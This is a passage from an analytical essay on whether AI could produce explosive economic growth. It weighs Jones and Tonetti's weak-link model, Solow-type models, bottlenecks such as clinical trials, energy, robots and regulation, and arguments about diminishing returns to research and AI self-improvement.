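Computing is such a case. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can manipulate huge tables of numbers almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which table to use and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to the owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect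 if σ is below 1.

This is strong evidence that making a machine cheaper at what it already does has limited value, but weaker evidence about AI, because a machine's share of income can also rise when it takes over new tasks from people. The income data come from a December 2024 release, so they largely exclude the current boom in AI data centres.

Studies of capital and labour also support a low σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that estimates it at 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Firms can replace labour partly by automating new tasks, so in Jones and Tonetti's model the σ between tasks must be lower still.

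### How much past growth came from machines

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link model to explain US productivity since 1950. In their model, either a machine or a person does each task, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving much faster than people do. For example, combine harvesters improve with every model, while a farmhand with a scythe cuts about as much wheat as one did two generations ago.

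They express TFP growth as

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Baseline growth includes people's improvement at each task and everything else the model leaves out. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that baseline growth was at most −0.1%. Multiplying 3.6% by capital's share gives about 1.3% a year, so machines account for essentially all of the growth in TFP. This is plausible because a graduate today, given only pencil and paper, would probably not write an essay or solve equations much better than a graduate of 1950.

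They then estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the tasks people still did would have limited growth.

This calculation required the share of tasks that machines performed in each decade. No such statistics exist, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

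Their results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines drove growth. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more. In February they said that automation explained around half of past growth, according to Balsinde's summary of their talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*. It is reasonable to believe that automation mattered a great deal to past growth, but not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

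In 2023 people did only 19% of the tasks but received 58% of the income, because weak links are scarce and therefore well paid. A claim that AI can do "80% of tasks" may therefore cover much less than 80% of costs, and the cost share is the figure that belongs in the table above.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They simulate two speeds of improvement, starting in 2020. In the slow version, machines improve as they have in American business as a whole. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

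| How fast machines improve | Growth at the start | Later growth | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in business as a whole | 2.0% | 2.5% by 2075 | 13% above trend in 2060 |
| As in the computer industry | 4.2% | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

These figures are from the paper's version of 29 March 2026. Slides that Jones presented on 1 May show faster growth in the second scenario (4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13.0%) and almost no change in the slow one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on a later talk by Jones, dates the 13% to 2040.

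No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model no longer describes a real economy when it predicts infinite income. The important result is that the explosion comes late. Even if every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth takes two decades to reach about 10%. The US economy is not on that path either, since it grew 2.4% over the past year, well below the 4.2% at which the fast scenario begins.

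Each scenario has three possible endings. If machines eventually learn every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In a middle case, human tasks dwindle but never disappear. In the slow scenario, the three cases look almost identical for 75 years.

Several assumptions produce the slow pace. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, keep the list of tasks fixed, hold investment at 20% of GDP and assume that new ideas get harder to find. They also give a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode:

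(people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

Growth explodes if the result is above 1. If people improve by 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and output initially grows by 3%, the result is just below 1 at the slow scenario's automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at the fast scenario's 4%.

The dividing line between explosive and non-explosive growth is an automation rate of about 1.75%, very close to the 1.7% estimate obtained by asking ChatGPT. We therefore cannot use the model to determine whether growth will explode in the very long run. The model is more informative about timing, because an economy near the dividing line speeds up extremely slowly whichever side it is on. In the slow scenario, growth eventually approaches 19% a year but reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

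### Models without a human bottleneck

Economists who expect AI to have larger effects use many of the same tools. Erdil and Besiroglu's review finds that standard growth models tend to predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. One reason is that extra output can fund more AI workers and more research, which raise output further. Another is that the number of AI workers can grow much faster than any human population. Rapid automation can also cause a burst of fast growth even if it produces only a one-off gain.

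The table of free tasks shows how large such a burst could be. If AI made 90% of the economy free over 20 years, income would rise tenfold at σ = 0, or 12% a year. At σ = 0.5 it would rise a hundredfold, or 26% a year. This would be a level effect rather than a permanent increase in the growth rate, but the distinction would matter little to people living through those 20 years.

GATE, a model by the research institute Epoch AI, adds the investment that automation needs. Companies invest in chips and better algorithms, the resulting computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. In GATE, growth can become explosive before AI can do every task. The model treats computing power as the main requirement for automating a task, so its projections will be too optimistic if a lack of robot hands, safety approval or customer trust delays the automation of some tasks.

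The simplest explosive model is a version of the one that Robert Solow published in 1956. Normally, an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines replace labour entirely, this problem disappears. A robot factory can build a second robot factory, which is as useful as the first. The growth rate is then

share of output invested × output per pound of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

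In Jones and Tonetti's model, each year the economy invests 20% of its output, each pound of machines produces 40p of output, and 5% of machines wear out.

| Share of output invested | Yearly output per £1 of machines | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £0.40 | 3% |
| 20% | £0.80 | 11% |
| 50% | £0.40 | 15% |
| 50% | £0.80 | 35% |

Full automation alone therefore gives growth of only 3%, about the same as before. It removes a limit on growth, but faster growth also requires either that people save far more of what they earn or that robots produce much more than today's machines for the same money. Both are possible. Robots that could work day and night without wages might well produce more per pound spent, and the resulting profits would give investors a strong reason to build more of them.

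### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard theory limits growth to single digits. They build a similar "souped-up Solow model" and say that harmless-looking numbers are enough to make its growth explode. They object that all five conditions are built into such models as unstated assumptions.

The most basic is fast automation of the whole economy, meaning that s in the table gets close to 100%. People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas expect them to spend more on the rest instead, including messy jobs, services that people value because a person provides them, and goods that need scarce materials. This is the Baumol effect again. A family that saves £5,000 a year on software and legal advice may spend the money on a better nursing home, where productivity grows slowly.

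Somebody must also buy the extra output, and firms must invest enough to produce it. Moll and Imas stress that AI differs from a million new workers, who could take the jobs that machines cannot do and would spend their wages. If the income from AI goes mainly to a few owners who neither spend nor invest it, demand could fall short. But owners who expect high returns have good reason to invest, which makes a shortfall less likely.

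The remaining conditions are that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much value and that automated research makes technology improve explosively. Moll and Imas note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

The five conditions are more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time, but AI that could automate the whole economy could probably also do much of its research and defend its computers. The conditions are probably not all strictly necessary either. In the Solow-type calculation above, investing half of output gives growth of 15% with no improvement in technology. People would have to give up a great deal of consumption to invest that much, so double-digit growth would be much easier to reach with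 explosive technological progress.

The first two conditions are much harder to do without. If they don't hold, no amount of investment in robots can remove the shortage of whatever only people can do.

### Does the past say anything about AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that economists keep building models that would have looked familiar ten years ago. He criticises an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to at least 40 years of data, so developments in the last three to five years hardly affect it. The fast scenario in the March version partly addresses this criticism by assuming that machines improve far more quickly than they have in most industries, though it still bases that speed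 on the history of computers.

Coey also thinks that the model spreads new ideas too evenly. In the model, a single stock of knowledge improves machines at every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. If a shortage of electricians was holding up every building site, a robot electrician would be very valuable. This is a fair criticism, but incentives help only if the technology can be made to work. Childcare, nursing and construction have been expensive for decades, even though inventors have had every reason to make them cheaper.

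He also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that can grow much faster than the human workforce. This would raise the growth the model predicts, though perhaps by less than it seems, because Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper. A billion digital workers would make office work abundant, but they would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that still need people.

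Coey's stronger criticism is that Jones and Tonetti's model assigns each task entirely to a person or to a machine, so better machines never make a person faster at a human task. In practice, a nurse who spends less time on notes can see more patients, and an electrician can ask an AI to interpret an unfamiliar wiring diagram. Jones and Tonetti would count the notes as a separate task, but where the help is part of the same task, as with the diagram, their model underestimates growth. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he does not estimate how much difference they would make.

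### Where the two sides really differ

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The supply of human workers cannot be increased quickly, but if robots could do every job, a shortage in any one job would last only until a factory had built enough robots to fill it.

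That is mostly right, although σ would still matter for anything else in short supply, and Bayesian Investor accepts that limits such as energy would remain. But the two camps disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do almost all the work that now requires people. With the same σ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's model gives growth of about 2% or nearly 10% in 2040, depending on how quickly machines improve and take over human tasks.

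The two sides have very different speeds of automation in mind. The number of tasks that need people halves in about 41 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and in 16 to 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. To take over 90% of these tasks in ten years, machines would have to take over about 23% of the remaining ones every year. That is more than 13 times the historical rate and more than five times the computer industry's.

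Bayesian Investor thinks something like this will happen because AI can now learn generally and apply what it learns in one task to others. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade, and says the main obstacles are fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems. Jones and Tonetti think that tasks such as comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class will probably need people for decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on.

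His evidence is mostly about cognitive work, where AI has improved very quickly, and his argument depends on assuming that physical work will follow. Suppose AI made all cognitive work free within 15 years, and everyone who had done it moved to other jobs. Using Jones and Tonetti's figure of a third of GDP for cognitive work, annual growth would be about 4 percentage points higher at σ = 0.3, and between 5 and 6 points higher at σ = 0.5. Added to the usual 2%, that would be the fastest sustained growth the United States has had in modern times, but still below 10%. Double-digit growth would require machines that also did much of the physical work, or research that advanced fast enough to make up for their absence.

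## Theory: physical processes, institutions and agreement between people

However fast research advances, people still have to test treatments on patients, build things and get their neighbours to agree. Dario Amodei accepts this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. For example, an extra worker adds much less to a farm's output when the farm has little land. Amodei asks how much more would get done if workers were smarter and everything else stayed the same. He thinks the gain would often be small at first, because experiments take time, data are scarce and people have to obey the law. But he expects AI to find ways around more and more of these limits.

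A limit can delay the gains from AI, spreading them over more years and so lowering yearly growth, or it can cap them permanently.

### How much sooner a drug could arrive

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published a widely used set of typical drug development times, which add up to 13.5 years. The table shows how that total would change if AI found the right molecule instantly, and then if trials on people also took half as long.

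| Stage | Typical years | Instant discovery | Trials also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and on animals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Phase III: confirmation in a large group | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
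| **Total** | **13.5** | **9** | **5.75** |

If AI made drug discovery instant, developing a drug would take a third less time. Halving the time spent on trials as well would bring the saving to 57%. Instant discovery is a generous assumption, because chemists have to make molecules and test them on cells as well as think of them. In their essay for The Gradient, Ramani and Wang imagine research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summarising, people still have to pipette the fluids before anyone can write the next paper.

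Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because researchers have to evaluate drugs that barely work. The statistics support him, since a trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group to detect a drug's effect reliably, where d is the effect divided by the typical spread in patients' outcomes. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, or 800 in total, while a powerful one with d = 0.8 needs only 50 in total, which a hospital can recruit much faster.

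Other waits are harder to shorten. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia over five years takes about five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Detecting rare side effects also requires large numbers of patients, however well the drug works. If 3,000 people take it and none suffers a particular harm, doctors can be 95% confident only that the harm affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Covid vaccines took less than a year to develop in 2020, partly because governments paid companies to run several stages at once, and partly because the virus was spreading so quickly that trials could show within months whether the vaccines worked.

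These waits delay new medicines without limiting how many eventually arrive. If ten times as many drugs enter the process, ten times as many can come out, even if each still takes nine years. AI could also choose better candidates. On Paul's figures, about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach patients, and only 34% of those that get to phase II pass it. Doubling that pass rate would raise the number reaching patients from about 12 to 23, even if trials took just as long.

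Amodei predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Even if clinical trials took half their usual time, a drug that AI invented at the end of year five would not reach patients until almost the end of year eleven. He could be right about the pace of laboratory research, but the effects on health and GDP could still take considerably longer.

### Electricity, chips and robots

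AI depends on data centres and transmission lines that take years to build. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that their use would grow by around 15% a year, to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. According to the agency, a company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight.

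Memory chips are scarce too. Micron, one of three companies that make nearly all the fast memory that AI processors need, told investors in December 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 supply of this memory. The company could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand for memory, and expected its next American factory to start production in mid-2027.

High prices encourage companies to build more, so shortages like these usually end. In an economy growing explosively, though, they would keep coming back. An economy growing 30% a year nearly triples in four years and is eight times as large after eight. Engineers starting work on a transmission line today would have to design it for an economy three to eight times the present size.

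Energy could eventually limit growth, but only at a level far above today's energy use. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the sun as people now use. If energy use rose by 30% a year in step with output, it would reach that level in about 35 years. Explosive growth would therefore have to end within a few decades or use far less energy per pound of output, but AI would already have transformed the economy by then.

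Robots would relieve the shortage of people for physical work, but engineers have long struggled with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines need much more computation for tasks people find easy, such as gripping a cup, than for tasks people find hard, such as algebra. The preprint *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to a model of growth. In its numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years.

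These dates are not reliable. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can do 10²² operations per second, but his example uses that figure as their total for a year, which is about 32 million times too low. Correcting this brings physical automation forward from 92 years away to about six. The economy in his example also has only half a million workers, and scaling it up to the world's 3.5 billion or so pushes the date back to around 50 years away. If computing power then doubled every year, instead of growing by 22% as he assumes, physical automation would arrive in about 14 years.

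Bara's distinction between finite and infinite computing requirements is more useful. A physical task that needs a huge but finite amount of computation is automated late, while people go on doing any task for which no amount is enough. Even if people did all the physical work, output in his model would grow by 10 to 11% a year when computing power grew by 22% a year. This is because he sets σ at 1, which makes office work a better substitute for physical work than the evidence suggests.

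No law of physics seems to rule out a machine that can do what a human body does on about 100 watts, so the shortage of capable robots is probably temporary, though it could last a long time. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, but the public couldn't hail one of its taxis without a driver until 2020, and then only in one American city. Factories also need time to make robots in large numbers. If they built 100,000 general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would pass a billion in total in the fourteenth year. They would then be making several times as many robots a year as the world now makes cars.

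### Permission and liability

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado argues that the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health have little to do with computers. Local politics decides how many homes a city allows, so a builder whose robots could finish a house in a day would still have to wait for planning permission. A new solar farm, mine or power line can face years of paperwork, public opposition and lawsuits. Clinical trials now cost $500,000 per patient, up from $10,000, and he blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

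Ramani and Wang say these four industries make up over a third of US GDP. They also cite London Underground train drivers, who earn close to twice the national median even though the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. On the older lines, the obstacles are the cost of conversion and union resistance, and more capable AI would do little to reduce either.

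Rules can limit output more than a shortage of workers does. If AI freed a million office workers and they all became builders, a city that allowed 10,000 new homes a year would still get only 10,000. But the cap applies only to housing, and people can spend their money on other things.

Dourado goes further and predicts that without political reform, productivity will stagnate "no matter how good AI models get". His evidence doesn't show this. If a third of the economy didn't grow and the rest grew by 6% a year, total growth would start at 4%, although the Baumol effect would gradually slow it. He admits that he might be wrong, as he was in the late 1990s when he decided that online video would never work, but adds that he would have been right to predict that online video would do little for growth.

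Some of Dourado's examples also show that rules can change. He complains that it took a pandemic to get even modest telemedicine. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. These political limits delay the effects of AI, often for decades, and nobody can predict very well when they will end.

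Liability slows adoption even where the law allows it. Suppose an AI diagnosis saves a clinic £20 per patient, but one in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs £500,000 in compensation. The expected compensation is £50 per patient, so the clinic should refuse the tool until mistakes are rarer than one in 25,000. A more intelligent system might well achieve that, but proving it would take about 75,000 cases without a serious mistake, by the same reasoning as for rare side effects.

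Some rules require a person to do the work, which limits how much AI can help until the rules change. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) begins with the rules against practising law without a licence, which may keep consumers from using AI that could help them. In *YLS AI policy and the legal system*, Curl adds that AI's help is also limited by opponents who use the same tools and by the speed of the people who stay involved. A judge who needs half an hour for each case can decide only 16 in an eight-hour day, even if AI prepares every document in seconds.

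Competition between countries could put pressure on such rules. If one country allowed AI everywhere and grew by 10% a year while a more cautious rival grew by 2%, the first country's economy would more than double relative to its rival's within ten years. Few governments would ignore that gap, particularly if the stronger economy also paid for a stronger army. Drug companies can already run trials abroad, and Amodei suggests that AI could help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

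Past experience suggests that competition between countries puts little pressure on them to change their rules when the gap between them is small or the product does not cross borders. Dourado notes that English-speaking countries pay unusually high prices to build underground railways. Cheaper lines in cities such as Madrid have not led them to reform, because tunnels cannot be imported. Competition is therefore more likely to loosen the rules on weapons, chips and software than those on housing or nursing.

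### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects over decades. Narayanan's presentation of their argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Second, companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Third, individuals start using those products, perhaps to make simple apps. Fourth, organisations and laws adapt, as factories did when they reorganised to use electricity. Better models speed up the first stage directly and the others much less.

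Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. AI in these areas lags decades behind the latest methods, they write in a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, because nobody can foresee every situation a complicated model will encounter. They give the example of a tool made by the medical software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

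The example supports their point about testing but weakens their claim that safety concerns already strictly limit how fast AI is adopted. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017, and that it did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug and device regulator. A flawed product therefore spread widely in one of the most cautious industries. Hospitals may be more careful after such a failure, or they may adopt the next tool just as readily.

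Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of their argument. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a mere bias. People once had to wait for computers and internet connections to become affordable, but a company can now offer a new AI capability to hundreds of millions of users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still need to learn what the tools are good for.

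One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that a delay in adoption can end abruptly. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Users in that case needed only a product that made the choice for them, rather than years to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from medicine is stronger. Most American doctors in a survey said they used AI, but much of this was for transcription and similar work, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

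They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, although they doubt that self-improvement would remove obstacles outside the technology. They do not extend the argument about slow adoption to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, as they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

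Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is partly a recommendation, since they think many limits on AI should stay outside the system's control. A government that disagreed could remove some of those limits. They decline to say what happens once AI has spread through the economy, so their argument supports a long delay but not a permanent cap.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Ramani and Wang argue that AI will also lack some of the knowledge it needs. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it without being able to explain it. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and borrow an example from the writer Dan Wang. Someone who has never cooked probably won't make a great meal, even with a superb kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe. Other knowledge is easy to explain, but no one has recorded it. Ramani and Wang say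 they are constantly surprised at work by how many questions only an expert can answer.

Tacit knowledge has proved less of a barrier than it once seemed. Programmers never managed to write rules for recognising a cat, but software learned to do it from examples. Ramani and Wang accept that AI could learn in the same way on the job, though they find this hard to imagine for tasks such as running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim. Learning on the job is another source of delay, because practice takes time and some mistakes are unacceptable. Once one robot has learned to cook, however, its owner can copy the skill to a million others, while every human cook has to learn from scratch.

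They also respond to people who expect automated AI research to overcome every obstacle, arguing that we might have to solve every other problem before we could build an intelligence able to solve them. That seems too pessimistic, because an AI doesn't have to know how to teach swimming to design a better robot hand. Their argument is more convincing for research that depends on laboratories, patients or experience that people have never written down.

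Ramani and Wang come closest to identifying a permanent cap on growth when they discuss what people want from one another. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet people still watch humans play. Pupils may work hard because a teacher they like expects them to. If people want some things only from other people, better machines cannot supply them, and the Baumol effect would eventually cap measured growth. But it would be odd to call that a failure of AI, since people would be getting what they preferred.

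### Projects that anyone can block

Many useful projects need several parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes have become obvious. They also say that veto points have accumulated over decades and weakened the US government's ability to act.

A project that needs many parties' consent can be unlikely to go ahead even when each party is likely to agree. If a railway needs the consent of 30 parties and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. AI that found better routes and fairer compensation might raise each party's chance to 99%, which would raise the chance that they all agree to 74%. But if AI also made objecting so easy that the number of parties with a say rose to 100, that chance would fall to 37%.

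*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, suggests that AI agents could search, negotiate and write contracts at almost no cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would reach every deal that could benefit them all. The paper also warns that agents could flood markets with messages and make prices harder to compare, so the overall effect on welfare remains uncertain.

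Suppose a builder would gain £50,000 by working at night, and the noise would cost each of 200 households £100. The builder could compensate everyone with £20,000 and still be £30,000 better off. But if each negotiation costs £200, the talks would cost £40,000, which is more than the builder would gain, so the deal fails. If an AI agent can handle each negotiation for £1, the talks would cost only £200 and the work can go ahead.

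People still have a reason to bluff when negotiations are inexpensive. Any one of the households could pretend to hate noise and demand £20,000 for its signature, and the builder could not easily tell whether it was lying. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. In their standard example, where both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, the best possible procedure achieves 84% of the available gains.

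Agreement is much harder in large groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when each person has a veto and only they know how much a project is worth to them, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero as the group grows. AI might estimate people's true valuations from their behaviour, but people would then have good reason to disguise that behaviour. AI agents are therefore likely to help most with deals between two parties who can both go elsewhere, such as a buyer and one of many suppliers, and least with projects that many people can block, such as railways, power lines and new housing.

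Societies usually deal with vetoes by removing them. A majority vote can bind the minority, and compulsory purchase lets a government take land for a railway at a price that a court considers fair. Until someone with the authority changes the rules, the need for unanimous agreement can limit what a town or country builds, however cheaply robots could build it.

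## Theory: diminishing returns to research, and AI that improves AI

Research could remove many of the limits on growth, though not legal ones such as planning laws. If AI did the work of inventors, it could design a robot that rewires old houses, then a cheaper battery for the robot, then a better AI to design later inventions. This is the strongest reply to the sceptics. Whether it is right depends on how quickly automated research grows compared with how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

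### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the research that industries do with the progress they make. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining them took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research, therefore halved about every ten years.

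*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. AI could be much better at research than any human, but it too would be left with the harder discoveries.

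### The research equation

Economists describe this with a short equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress 62% faster. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If effort stays constant, doubling A halves the growth rate when β = 1 and cuts it by 29% when β = 0.5.

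Suppose that AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of technology takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table uses λ = 0.7 and an assumed first doubling time of one year.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 23% longer | Same length | 13% shorter |
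| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop them.

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so evidence of diminishing returns doesn't settle the argument. The outcome depends on the return to research, λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, a return of about 5. This is the standard example of diminishing returns, yet it is well above the threshold for an explosion. Chip technology hasn't exploded because doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't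 double the amount of research done on chips.

Automated research could fall short in the same way. If it also needs something that grows slowly, such as experiments on patients, total effort will grow more slowly than A. For example, if effort rises only with the square root of A and β = 0.5, each doubling would take 11% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

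Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea, considers a machine that is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In a model by Nick Bostrom, another defender, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

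Thorstad argues that claims this large need very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth doesn't provide it because such periods often end. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but the population is now a little over 8 billion.

Besides ideas becoming harder to find, Thorstad points to the same kinds of weak links and physical limits as the economic sceptics. Cutting nine-tenths of a program's running time would make it only ten times as fast, and better hardware would still need new mines and factories.

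Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

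The chess and Go results are less damaging than they look, because the Elo ratings used in both games are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially.

Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR has since published a candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year, which counts against the claim that gains are linear at best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods have made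 it about three times as effective each year. Together that is a twelve- to fifteenfold increase a year. Time horizons have therefore grown more slowly than the resources behind them, which partly supports Thorstad's wider point about diminishing returns.

Chalmers himself argues that slightly better designers produce much better designs. He says that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they could not have designed a computer.

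Bostrom suggests that an AI could improve quickly by learning from far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that changes like this would help at first, but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue for long enough.

These are strong objections to the singularity, but they support the economic sceptics less. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker claims about economic growth, which he thinks deserve serious consideration. A tenfold increase in the speed of research would fall short of a singularity, but it would still be an enormous change. He is right that even mild diminishing returns add up over many rounds of self-improvement. But growth in research effort adds up too, which is why each doubling in the last column of the table still takes less time than the one before.

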